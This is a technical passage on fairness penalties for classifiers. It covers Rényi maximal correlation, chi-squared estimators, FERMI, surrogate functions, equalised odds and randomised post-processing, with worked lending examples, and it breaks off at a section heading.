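Age in years and income have too many values for this approach. If every applicant in a sample has a different age, the sample's maximal correlation is useless. The function g can replace each age with that applicant's score while f leaves the scores unchanged, which makes the correlation exactly 1 even if the scores are random numbers. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) illustrate this in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* with a jagged line that passes through every data point.

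A usable estimator must restrict the functions f and g. It misses real dependence if the restriction is too tight, and finds dependence that exists only in the sample if it is too loose. Discretising the attribute is one such restriction, but it puts people just either side of a boundary in different groups. Mary and colleagues set out to avoid these threshold effects.

Mary and colleagues penalise chi-squared dependence, which is never smaller than ρ². They estimate it by kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each data point and adds the curves up into a smooth joint density of prediction and attribute. The densities have gradients, so the penalty works with neural networks. For equalised odds, they first cap the largest conditional maximal correlation, then replace the cap with a penalty on the sum of the conditional chi-squared values.

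Mary and colleagues set the width of the bell curves by Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the number of data points and their spread, according to Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*. For 200 values, the simplest form of the rule gives a width of about 0.37 standard deviations. Smoothing at that width largely removes much finer patterns, such as a score that rises and falls several times with age. In Giuliani and Lombardi's tests on artificial data, the kernel estimate often fell below the correct value.

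The chi-squared bound can also be loose. If prediction and attribute are jointly normal with correlation r, the singular values after the first are |r|, r², |r|³ and so on, so chi-squared, the sum of their squares, is r²/(1 − r²). At r = 0.3, chi-squared is 0.099 and ρ² is 0.09. At r = 0.9, chi-squared is 4.26 and ρ² is 0.81. Grari and colleagues warn that a chi-squared penalty may be too heavy for some useful models. This is mainly a concern when dependence is strong, since the two measures converge as r approaches zero.

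Neural networks offer a way to estimate maximal correlation directly. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, train one network for f and another for g alongside the predictor. For each batch of examples, the algorithm:

1. passes the predictions through f and the attribute values through g;
2. standardises both sets of outputs to mean zero and variance one within the batch;
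3. averages their products, which gives the estimated correlation;
4. changes f and g by one step to increase this correlation;
5. changes the predictor by one step to reduce its loss plus λ times the correlation.

The method also handles equalised residuals, which requires the prediction error to be independent of the attribute. In Grari and colleagues' example, young drivers make more expensive insurance claims than older ones. Demographic parity would give all ages the same average price, so older drivers would pay more than their claims cost. Equalised residuals allows prices to differ with age as long as the prediction errors are independent of age.

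An older kind of adversarial training uses a single network that predicts the attribute from the model's output. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, show that such a network can miss dependence if it minimises squared error on a numerical attribute. For the lender that approves only the middle-aged, with age bands coded −1, 0 and 1, the average band is 0 among both approved and refused applicants. The network's best prediction is therefore always 0, and it detects no dependence, although the maximal correlation is 1. A second network g solves this by recoding the attribute. Grari and colleagues also prove that, with suitable networks, the two-network estimate converges to the true maximal correlation as the sample grows. This result assumes the two variables are fixed, whereas the predictions change at every step of training.

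Lee and colleagues also use two small networks, but with a penalty called Soft-HGR. In its standard form, for functions with a single output and mean zero, Soft-HGR is the maximum of

E[f(Ŷ) g(S)] − ½ Var(f(Ŷ)) Var(g(S)).

The second term replaces the requirement that both variances equal one, so the algorithm doesn't have to standardise the outputs. If f and g are the pair that attains the maximum in the definition of ρ, multiplied by constants whose product is c, the expression equals cρ − c²/2. It is largest at c = ρ, where it equals ρ²/2. Minimising Soft-HGR therefore means minimising half the squared maximal correlation.

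### How far to trust the estimates

Grari and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial samples of 500 pairs with varying amounts of noise. Their networks always gave higher values than the kernel method or a method based on random projections. They took this as a sign of accuracy, arguing that a restricted set of functions cannot exceed the true maximum. This is correct for the sample maximum, but that maximum is 1 for continuous data. The networks can therefore easily exceed the population value, and a higher estimate may only mean that they have fitted more noise.

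Giuliani and Lombardi found evidence of this. For noisy points around a circle, the neural estimate was higher than the correct value, and the correlation was weaker when they applied the learned functions to new points from the same distribution. Runs on the same data with different random seeds also gave noticeably different estimates.

They propose polynomials for f and g instead. The developer chooses the highest power of each variable, and an optimiser finds the coefficients, giving the same result on every run. Raising the highest power can never lower the estimate, so the developer can raise it until the gain becomes small. On the three datasets they examined, this happened at about the third power. However, polynomials with powers up to five underestimated the dependence in y = sin(x²), which oscillates too quickly for them to fit.

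A faster version leaves one variable unchanged and transforms only the other with a fitted polynomial, then swaps their roles and keeps the larger correlation. This takes only ordinary least squares, but it misses dependence in cases such as points on a circle, where neither variable is a function of the other. On Adult with age as the protected attribute, training took 15 seconds without a penalty, 22 with the faster version, 57 with two polynomials and 73 with neural networks.

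Giuliani and Lombardi also let the developer set a target τ directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Their penalty is λ max(0, ρ − τ), and the algorithm increases λ while the estimated ρ exceeds τ. However, the target applies only to the training data. On Communities and Crime, with τ = 0.3, the model trained with the neural penalty reached 0.30 on the training data but 0.46 on held-out data. The model trained with two polynomials reached 0.28 and 0.37, respectively. Both held-out figures exceed the target, but they are not directly comparable because each model's correlation was measured with its own estimator.

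Outliers are another source of false dependence. Suppose one applicant in 200 is 97 years old and has the lowest score. If f and g each give that applicant a huge value and everybody else nearly the same small one, the correlation between f and g is close to 1. In *SHGR*, Stocksieker and Pommeret (2025) reduce this effect by correlating the ranks of f and g instead of their values. The unusual applicant is then only one rank away from the next, however extreme the value. They tested the measure on artificial data and on selecting features for prediction, but these tests don't show how well it would work as a training penalty.

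Estimators can disagree even about which results are fairer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compares methods that measure fairness in regression by estimating density ratios, such as the one in chi-squared dependence. It compares the methods' rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For independence, ordinary and ridge logistic regression agreed perfectly, but the correlations between two kernel methods ranged from 0.45 to −0.47. A fairness figure for a continuous attribute therefore means little unless the developer names the estimator.

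### Why small batches bias the penalty

Developers usually train large models on minibatches, small random samples of the training data, because the full dataset doesn't fit in memory. The average prediction loss on a random minibatch is an unbiased estimate, meaning that on average it equals the loss on the full dataset. Minibatch estimates of maximal correlation and chi-squared dependence are biased, because their formulas divide some averages by others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

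Suppose a model gives half of each group a score of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity exactly and the true penalty is zero. If a minibatch contains one randomly drawn person from each group, their scores are equal half the time, and the estimated ρ² is 0. The other half of the time, the scores differ by 0.4 and the estimate is 0.16. The average estimate is therefore 0.08.

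Such a penalty falls when all scores become more alike, so training on it can make the model less informative without making it fairer. In this example the bias is about 0.16 divided by the minibatch size. With 200 people it is only 0.0008, which may help explain why Mary and colleagues found that their penalty worked smoothly with minibatches of that size. Small groups are also a problem, because if 1% of applicants belong to a minority, 53% of minibatches of 64 contain none of them and so provide no information about the gap.

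Lowy and colleagues point out that several earlier methods, including that of Mary and colleagues, are not guaranteed to converge with minibatches, because nobody had a straightforward way to estimate their gradients without bias. These methods may still converge, and the bias may be harmless when batches are large and no group is rare.

### FERMI

Lowy and colleagues' algorithm, FERMI, removes the ratio by writing it as a maximum. For any numbers a and b with b positive,

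a²/b = max over w of (2aw − bw²),

and the maximum is at w = a/b. In the formula for chi-squared dependence, the term for label i and group r is p(i, r)²/(p(i)p(r)). Setting a = p(i, r)/√p(r) and b = p(i) turns each term into a maximum over its own w. These numbers together form a matrix W, with one entry for each combination of group and label.

For the two-group lender, the cell for approved members of A has p(i, r) = 0.3, and both marginal probabilities are 0.5. The best w is 0.849, which makes the term 0.36. The other three terms are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.36, so the total is 1.04. Subtracting 1 gives χ² = 0.04, which matches the earlier result.

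With W fixed, the expression is an average of contributions from each applicant. The group shares p(r) do not depend on the model, so FERMI computes them once from the full dataset. A random minibatch then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even if it contains only one applicant. In the example where half of each group scores 0.7 and half 0.3, every entry of the best W is √0.5 and each applicant's contribution is zero, so the false penalty of 0.08 disappears.

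At each step, FERMI draws a minibatch, moves θ slightly to reduce the loss plus penalty, and moves W slightly to increase the penalty. It has to move W gradually because solving for the best W on each minibatch would mean computing a/b from that minibatch, which would bring back the biased ratio. The same is true of Baharlouei and colleagues' method for two groups. Their objective is also an average over applicants when w is fixed, and the bias enters only if a developer recomputes w from a minibatch.

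Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches an ε-stationary point with any batch size. They assume that the loss and the soft scores change smoothly with θ, that every group appears in the data, and that the average score for each label stays above a positive constant. Without the last assumption, the bound worsens from order ε⁻⁵ to order ε⁻⁸. The guarantee holds on average over the random choice of minibatches, so an individual run may do worse.

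| Method | Examples used per step | Order of the bound | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baharlouei and colleagues, several groups | All | ε⁻⁴ | Iterations |
| Baharlouei and colleagues, two groups | All | ε⁻² | Iterations |
| FERMI | Any number | ε⁻⁵ | Gradient evaluations |
| FERMI | Order ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | Gradient evaluations |
| FERMI | All | ε⁻² | Iterations |

One iteration over N training examples takes N gradient evaluations, so the full-data version of FERMI needs on the order of N ε⁻² evaluations. If we ignore constants, the bound for single-person batches is better only when N exceeds ε⁻³, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.1 but a million for ε = 0.01. With batches of order ε⁻², N needs to exceed only ε⁻², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The theory therefore gives little reason to use very small batches on a dataset the size of Adult. There is more reason to use them when the model is so large that memory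 limits the batch size.

A second theorem covers new data from the same distribution. If the training set is large enough and the algorithm uses each example only once, FERMI finds an approximately stationary point of the objective for the whole population. The theorem does not state how large the training set must be, and it does not apply when developers go through their data many times, as they normally do.

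Because each person contributes separately to the penalty, FERMI can also estimate it when many people's protected attribute is unknown, using only the people for whom it is known. Lowy and colleagues tried this with 90% of the gender entries in the Adult dataset deleted at random. The estimate stays unbiased only if the entries are missing at random. If women are less likely than men to state their sex, or if those who state it differ from those who don't, the penalty will be wrong. Lee and colleagues tested a more extreme case, with the attribute available for only ten training samples.

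### What a stationary point does not promise

All these theorems guarantee that the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is small. Such a point may be the best model, but it may also be a much worse local minimum, or a saddle point, where the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. Lowy and colleagues note that even finding a local minimum is, in general, computationally intractable for non-convex problems.

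A stationary point can be a classifier that does not distinguish between applicants at all. Suppose a neural network with one hidden layer of tanh units has all its weights set to zero and gives every applicant the same score, equal to the overall repayment rate. No small change to a single weight alters the scores, and the output constant is already at its best value, so the gradient of the loss is zero. The penalty is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero too. The network is therefore a stationary point for every λ, and it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Training is unlikely to end there from random starting weights, but the theorems do not exclude it.

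The theorems also don't limit the unfairness of the finished model. When λ is small, the objective has stationary points where the groups' scores differ widely, because the loss outweighs the penalty. Lowy and colleagues write that FERMI can efficiently reach any trade-off between fairness and accuracy by varying λ, but they add in a footnote that this holds only to the extent that a stationary point is close to a true minimum. They also say that a larger λ requires more iterations. A developer who uses the same number of iterations for every λ may therefore get a trade-off curve that is worse at the fair end than the method can achieve.

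### Other divergences, changing data and privacy

Other f-divergences can also be written as maxima. For chi-squared dependence, Grari and colleagues' 2019 paper uses the formula

χ² = max over h of E[h(Ŷ, S)] − E[h(Ŷ, S′) + ¼h(Ŷ, S′)²],

where S′ is the attribute of a person drawn independently of Ŷ. A single neural network plays the part of h. For a fixed h this is again an average over examples, so it avoids the biased ratio and works for continuous attributes. Training the network is itself a non-convex problem, however, so the convergence proof for FERMI doesn't carry over. The f-FERM framework of Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn applies the same idea to a range of f-divergences with discrete labels and groups.

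A model that is fair on its training data may become unfair when the population changes, for example when a lender enters a new region. One version of f-FERM addresses this by training against the least favourable probabilities within a chosen distance of those in the training data. A larger distance protects against larger changes but usually reduces accuracy if the population stays the same.

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one person in the training data. The usual method caps the length of each person's gradient and adds random noise to the total. FERMI provides the separate gradient for each person that this method needs, unlike a ratio computed from a whole batch. The developer would also have to protect the group shares p(r), since they come from the same records. The smaller a group is, the more easily the noise hides a difference in how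 the model treats its members.

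## What the penalty guarantees once scores become yes-or-no decisions

Most lenders approve everyone whose soft score exceeds a threshold, but the penalties in FERMI and in Baharlouei and colleagues' paper use each group's average soft score. This average is the group's approval rate under a randomised classifier that approves each applicant with probability equal to their score. If a lender thresholds scores between 0 and 1, a group's approval rate can be very different from its average score.

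| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.6 for three quarters, 0.2 for one quarter |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Approved at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

The groups have equal average scores, so the squared maximal correlation and the chi-squared penalty are both zero. The decisions still violate demographic parity by 0.25, and if the groups are the same size, the maximal correlation between the decisions and S is 0.26.

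Raising λ may not narrow the gap in approval rates. Suppose each score equals the applicant's true probability of repaying. These scores minimise the expected log loss, the usual training loss for logistic regression, and the penalty is already zero. They are therefore optimal for every λ, so the gap stays at 0.25.

The lender could satisfy parity by approving each applicant with probability equal to their score, which would give both groups an expected approval rate of 50%. But accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 69%, because the lender would refuse many people who will probably repay and approve others who probably won't. A better randomised rule keeps the thresholded decisions for group A and approves a random two thirds of the applicants in group B who score 0.6, which also satisfies parity but has 75% accuracy.

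Small differences in scores near the threshold can produce large differences in approvals. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the lender approves all of A and none of B, yet with equal groups the squared penalty is only 0.0004. The penalty can also be positive when approval rates are equal. Suppose the lender approves half of group A, whose average score is 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.6 and half scores 0.2. The lender approves 50% of each group, but B's average score is only 0.4, so training may sacrifice accuracy to correct a disparity that the decisions don't have.

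These cases are constructed, and the mismatch is not always serious. Baharlouei and colleagues define their fairness violations by predicted labels. On the Adult dataset, the equal opportunity violation of their logistic regression approached zero as they raised λ from 0 to 1,000.

### Bringing scores and decisions closer together

One remedy is to make the whole distribution of scores independent of S, not just its average. Every threshold then approves the same share of each group. In the example, applicants in A score 0.9 or 0.1 and applicants in B score 0.6 or 0.2, so anyone can tell the group from the score, and the maximal correlation between the score itself and S is 1. A developer can penalise this correlation using the kernel or neural estimators designed for continuous variables.

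Agarwal and Deshpande use a similar idea for data that a regulator processes before release. They call the processed data fair if every classifier built on it is fair. They prove that such data can still support the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity, if the processing can use group membership and randomness. A model that doesn't receive the applicant's group has less freedom. Independence is also stricter than necessary for a lender that uses a single threshold, because it rules out scores that separate good and bad risks more sharply in one group than in the other.

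Another remedy is to sharpen the scores inside the penalty. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, study surrogates, the smooth functions that replace yes-or-no decisions in a fairness measure. They average the decision minus the surrogate within each group and call the difference between the two averages the surrogate-fairness gap. In the example, the decision minus the score is 0.1 or −0.1 in group A, which averages to zero. In group B it is 0.4 for three quarters of applicants and −0.2 for the rest, which averages to 0.25.

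Yao and colleagues use the surrogate σ(wx), where σ is the sigmoid function, x is the model's output before the sigmoid, and w controls the steepness. With w = 1, this is the ordinary soft score. With w = 5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.88, and the difference between the groups' averages rises from 0 to 0.16. With w = 10, the difference is 0.24, close to the true gap of 0.25.

A steeper sigmoid also has weaker gradients away from the threshold. At w = 10, the gradient for an applicant who scores 0.9 is about 30 million times smaller than at w = 1. Training then has to close the gap mainly by changing the scores of applicants near the threshold, which is harder if there are few of them.

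If every sharpened score is within γ of the corresponding hard label, the gap in approval rates is at most the gap in average scores plus 2γ. Yao and colleagues state a smaller bound, half the gap in average scores plus γ, but it cannot be right. If all scores are close to 1 in group A and close to 0 in group B, both gaps are close to 1, while their bound is close to one half.

They tested linear classifiers on Adult, Bank and COMPAS. The sharpened sigmoid produced fairer decisions than three surrogates with no upper limit, and its results varied less between runs. They did not test a Rényi penalty, but their plain sigmoid surrogate is closely related to one because, with two groups and a yes-or-no label, both depend on the difference between the groups' average soft scores. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a surrogate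 based on the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped function. On artificial data, this surrogate followed the true gap more closely than two older ones.

### When a relaxed constraint fails

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020), the best-known criticism of surrogates, examines cruder ones than the Rényi penalty. They include the constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which equalises the groups' average signed distance from the decision boundary. Suppose all ten applicants in A are at distance 1 on the approval side. In B, nine are at distance 1 on the refusal side and one is at distance 19 on the approval side. Both averages are 1, so the constraint holds exactly, although the lender approves everyone in A and one applicant in ten in B.

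Soft scores are less vulnerable to this failure because they cannot exceed 1. If the distances are log-odds, the average scores in this example are 0.73 and 0.34, so a Rényi penalty would be well above zero. Yao and colleagues found that more than 5% of people in Adult and COMPAS were unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side, so outliers are a practical concern for the linear constraint.

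The linear constraint also does not depend on the model's intercept. Changing the intercept adds the same amount to everyone's distance, which leaves the difference between the group averages unchanged but can move far more people across the threshold in one group than in the other.

The problem is worse for complex models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, varying the strictness of the linear constraint and the complexity of the decision boundary. With a complex boundary, tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in approval rates. They explain that a complex model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few people's distances from the boundary, which hardly affects the approval rates. A neural network trained with a Rényi penalty might similarly reduce the penalty by changing scores without changing many decisions, but Lohaus and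 colleagues did not test Rényi penalties.

SearchFair chooses the penalty weight λ by checking the model's yes-or-no decisions. Its penalty is signed, so a small λ leaves one group with the higher approval rate and a large λ favours the other group. Under certain conditions, including a strongly convex training objective, the gap in approval rates provably changes continuously with λ, so some value in between gives a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair searches for this value by repeatedly halving the interval, training a new model at each step.

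In tests on six datasets, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only one competing method matched it. Making a classifier fair sometimes reduced its accuracy. On Adult, every method that came close to demographic parity did so by giving almost everyone the same label.

A developer can also compare Rényi models trained with different λ by their hard labels, but this search has no similar guarantee. The Rényi penalty is squared, so it never favours reversing a disparity, and the gap in approval rates need not cross zero as λ grows. In the opening example, the gap is 0.25 for every λ. Setting a separate threshold for each group would not help there either. A deterministic rule based on those scores can approve only 0%, 50% or 100% of group A and 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of group B, so it can achieve parity only by approving everyone or no one.

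### Tied scores and demographic parity

Identical files cause the same difficulty in Agarwal and Deshpande's eight-applicant example. Under demographic parity, the best deterministic rule has an error of 1/2, while a randomised rule reaches 3/8.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate randomised rule is to rank the applicants in each group by their probability of repaying and approve the top share r of each group. If r falls within a set of tied applicants, the lender chooses among them at random. In the example, the error falls linearly from 1/2 at r = 0 to 3/8 at r = 1/2, then rises linearly back to 1/2 at r = 1. In general, the error is a convex function of r, so the best r is easy to find.

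This rule randomises decisions for at most one set of tied applicants in each group and gives everyone else a fixed decision. The benefit of randomisation therefore depends on how large the ties are. If no tied set contains more than 1% of its group, the lender can refuse everyone in the two sets it would have split at random, and the approval rates will differ by at most one percentage point.

The difficulty disappears if scores have a continuous distribution within each group, with no ties. As the lender raises a group's threshold, the approval rate falls from 100% to 0% without jumps, so the lender can reach any rate exactly. Agarwal and Deshpande cite a result by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that separate thresholds for each group are the most accurate way to satisfy parity when the probability of repaying has positive density everywhere between 0 and 1.

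A penalised model normally applies one threshold to everyone, so continuous scores alone are not enough for parity. Training also has to place the same share of each group above that threshold.

### Equalised odds without randomisation

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because two rates must match across groups, while changing a threshold moves both rates together. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) ask when a deterministic classifier can achieve it, including a probabilistic model whose user always picks the likelier label.

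Their Theorem 4 allows the rule to use both the group a and the other features x. It assumes that the true outcome depends on the group without being fully determined by it, that every combination of group and outcome occurs, and that the other features carry information about the outcome. The rule then satisfies equalised odds if and only if two conditions hold:

- (i) In every group, some applicants receive each label.
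- (ii) For each label and each true outcome y, the sum of P(x | a, y) over the feature values x that receive that label is the same in every group a.

The sum in condition (ii) is the share of people with outcome y in group a who receive the label, so this condition is equalised odds written in terms of features. Satisfying it means finding sets of feature values whose probabilities add up to the same totals in each group. Condition (i) excludes constant rules, such as approving everyone, even though they satisfy equalised odds, so the theorem is correct only for rules that use both labels.

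Tang and Zhang illustrate the theorem with a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose the feature is whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed:

| Share who are salaried | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, repayers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Case 1, defaulters | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Case 2, repayers | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Case 2, defaulters | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In case 1, the lender can approve salaried applicants in A and self-employed applicants in B. It then approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, which meets both conditions. Tang and Zhang chose these numbers to make the totals match, and see no reason to expect such a coincidence in real data. Equalised odds is also possible without group-specific rules. If the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome, any rule that uses only those features satisfies it.

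In case 2, approving only salaried applicants in A accepts 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, while approving only the self-employed accepts 40% and 60%. In B, the same two rules accept 20% and 70%, and 80% and 30%. None of A's pairs match B's, so the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalised odds approve everyone or no one.

A randomised rule can do better. The lender approves every salaried applicant in A and none of the self-employed. In B, it approves 28% of salaried applicants and 68% of the self-employed, chosen at random. It then approves 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups.

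Tang and Zhang conclude that deterministic classifiers cannot satisfy equalised odds in general. This is too strong when the features are continuous. The totals in condition (ii) can then take any intermediate value, and a theorem of Lyapunov implies that for any randomised rule, some deterministic rule has exactly the same error rates. For example, if applicants also state their income to the penny, the lender could replace the lottery in case 2 with the last two digits of the income. It would approve self-employed applicants in B with digits from 00 to 67, and salaried applicants with digits from 00 to 27. This works if the digits are evenly distributed and unrelated to anything else. Two applicants with the same file would always receive the same decision, but the choice would be as arbitrary as a lottery. Ordinary penalised training is also unlikely to find such a rule.

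The theorem concerns exact equality, and Tang and Zhang acknowledge that it doesn't show how close to equality a deterministic classifier can get. In case 2, approving salaried applicants in A and self-employed applicants in B makes approval rates differ between A and B by 0.2 among repayers and 0.1 among defaulters. With many features, the best deterministic rule may get much closer to equality.

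### Fairness on new data

A classifier that is exactly fair on its training data may be unfair on new applicants from the same population. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, and compared the gap between average outputs for men and women on training data with the same gap on new data. Every method they tried overfitted, especially with few training examples. Some fairness penalties reduced the overfitting slightly, while others increased it to as much as twice the level in ordinary training.

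They also prove upper limits on the average increase in the violation from training data to new data. For demographic parity with n training examples, of which n_A and n_B belong to the two groups, one version of the limit is

√( (n/2) × E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] × I ).

Here, I is the mutual information between the trained model's parameters and the features and groups of the people in the training data. It is large when the model has memorised details of those people. The true outcomes do not appear, because demographic parity does not depend on them.

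The limit also grows when one group is small. With 1,000 training examples, it is about 0.09 × √I for equal groups and 0.46 × √I when one group makes up 5% of the population. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome. If a fifth of the people in that 5% minority default, the smallest combination has only about ten examples.

These limits apply to any outputs between 0 and 1, whether soft scores or hard labels, but they do not limit the difference between the two. A small violation in training scores therefore guarantees little about decisions on new data.

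The mutual information is hard to estimate for a neural network, and the resulting limit may be too high to be useful. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter limits by pairing the data points and tossing a coin to choose which member of each pair to train on. They then measure how much can be inferred about the coin tosses from the model's fairness losses. In their experiments on COMPAS and Adult, these limits followed the measured overfitting closely.

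Because group sizes matter, they tried balanced batches, drawing half of each training batch from each group. They tested three penalties. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average scores, HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence, and Prejudice Remover is based on mutual information. The table shows the violation of demographic parity on COMPAS test data, with sex as the protected attribute.

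| Penalty | Training examples | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| DiffDP | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 250 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| HSIC | 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 250 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| Prejudice Remover | 2,500 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing helped every penalty, but probably not only by reducing overfitting. Overfitting should decrease as the training set grows, yet the violation for HSIC with ordinary batches was about 0.10 at both training-set sizes. Balancing may also have made the penalty stronger relative to the prediction loss.

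Laakom and colleagues tested three penalties, but not the Rényi penalty. DiffDP is the most similar of the three because, with two groups and a yes-or-no label, both it and the Rényi penalty depend on the difference in average scores between the groups. Balanced batches would also strengthen the Rényi penalty by increasing the factor q(1 − q), so a developer would need to choose λ again.

Balancing group sizes in the training set can also improve fairness. Yao and colleagues deleted members of the larger group at random or duplicated members of the smaller one, and the resulting classifiers were fairer on data with the original group sizes. Accuracy sometimes fell, which they attribute to the examples lost through deletion and to overfitting on the duplicates.

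Developers can check for overfitting by measuring approval rates on held-out people, but this is unreliable when one group is small. Yao and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the measured gap is at most ½√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are now the numbers of people tested. For 200 people in equal groups, this bound is 0.07. If ten of the 200 belong to the minority, it is 0.16.

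## How randomised post-processing works, and when it is provably best

To use the post-processing procedure of Hardt and colleagues, the lender needs a sample of people whose group, true outcome and classifier decision it knows. It uses this sample to calculate how often to reverse decisions in each group so that the final decisions satisfy equalised odds with as few errors as possible.

### Reversing decisions at random

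Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and half of each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 500 who would repay | 350 | 400 |
| Approved, of 500 who would default | 50 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| True positive rate | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Error | 20% | 25% |

The average error is 22.5%. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, A is at (0.1, 0.7) and B is at (0.3, 0.8). Equalised odds holds when the two points coincide. The lender can bring them together in four steps:

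1. Find the region each group can reach. The lender could refuse everyone in A, which gives (0, 0), approve everyone, which gives (1, 1), keep the classifier's decisions, or reverse them all, which gives (0.9, 0.3). Choosing among these four policies at random can produce any point in the quadrilateral between them, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the decision, the group and chance can leave it. For B the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.2).
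2. Find where the regions overlap. Neither group's present point is available to the other. At a false positive rate of 0.1, B's true positive rate can be at most 0.267, and at 0.3, A's can be at most 0.767.
3. Find the point in the overlap with the lowest error. Because half of each group would repay, the error at (x, y) is (x + 1 − y)/2. The best point is where the line from (0, 0) to B's point crosses the line from A's point to (1, 1). Solving 8x/3 = 0.7 + (x − 0.1)/3 gives x = 2/7 and y = 16/21, or about (0.286, 0.762).
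4. Find the probabilities that move each group there. In A, the lender keeps all approvals and also approves each refused applicant with probability p. Then 0.1 + 0.9p = 2/7, so p = 13/63, or 20.6%. In B, it keeps each approval with probability k and approves nobody else. Then 0.3k = 2/7, so k = 20/21, or 95.2%.

On average, the lender now approves 124 of the 600 applicants in A whom the classifier refused, and 93 of them will default. It refuses 26 of the 550 in B whom the classifier approved, and 19 of them would have repaid. Members of A receive more loans than before, but the error rises to 11/42, or 26.2%, in both groups.

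The same problem can be written as a linear programme, which standard software solves. Its four unknowns are the approval probabilities for each combination of group and original decision. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities for approved and refused members of A, and b₁ and b₀ those for B. Equalised odds requires

0.7a₁ + 0.3a₀ = 0.8b₁ + 0.2b₀ for people who would repay, and

0.1a₁ + 0.9a₀ = 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₀ for people who would default.

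The expected error is also linear in the unknowns. The solution is a₁ = 1, a₀ = 13/63, b₁ = 20/21 and b₀ = 0, as before.

Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. The solution with the lowest error then leaves decisions for A unchanged and randomly refuses one in eight of B's approved applicants, for an average error of 24.1%. Demographic parity replaces both equations with equal approval rates, and the solution with the lowest error refuses three in eleven of B's approved applicants, for an error of 25.9%. In both cases the lender meets the condition by refusing more applicants in B, and no additional applicants in A get loans.

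The rates in these equations are estimates from a sample. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove a conservative bound on the difference between a fixed classifier's measured and true violation of equalised odds. With 10,000 test cases split evenly among the four combinations of group and outcome, the difference is at most 0.10 with 95% confidence. If the smallest combination makes up 2.5% of people, the bound is 0.30.

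### Adjusting scores instead of decisions

Soft scores show how close an applicant came to the threshold and hard labels do not, so a lender can usually meet the same fairness condition with fewer errors by adjusting scores instead of labels.

Hardt and colleagues plot the false and true positive rates of each group at every possible threshold. This gives the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). Suppose the decisions about A in the previous example came from the strict threshold below, and the lender can also use two others:

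| Threshold for A | False positive rate | True positive rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.85 | 22.5% |
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.90 | 30% |

Suppose also that no threshold for B gives fewer errors than its current point, (0.3, 0.8). The lender can now leave B's decisions unchanged and move A to the same point by applying the strict threshold to a random half of A and the lenient threshold to the other half. Everyone in A who scores above the strict threshold gets a loan, nobody below the lenient one does, and applicants in between have a 50% chance. The error is 25% in both groups, compared with 26.2% when the lender adjusted only the hard labels.

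By design, the lottery makes decisions about A less accurate. The medium threshold would have an error of only 22.5% for A, but A's true positive rate would exceed B's by 0.05. Equalised odds doesn't allow this difference, so at each false positive rate, the group with the lower ROC curve limits the true positive rate for both groups. The lender can avoid randomising only where the curves cross at a useful point.

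The lender doesn't need the lottery to achieve equal opportunity. If A's curve is continuous, some threshold between strict and medium gives A a true positive rate of exactly 0.8.

Different ways of randomising can produce the same error rates but change different numbers of decisions. The lender could also bring A to (0.3, 0.8) by applying the medium threshold to ten in eleven applicants and approving 30% of the others at random. On average, this would change 20% of the original decisions about A, while mixing the strict and lenient thresholds would change 15%. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first choose the best error rates that the groups' ROC curves allow, then find the mixture of thresholds that reaches them with the fewest changed decisions.

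### Where to put the thresholds

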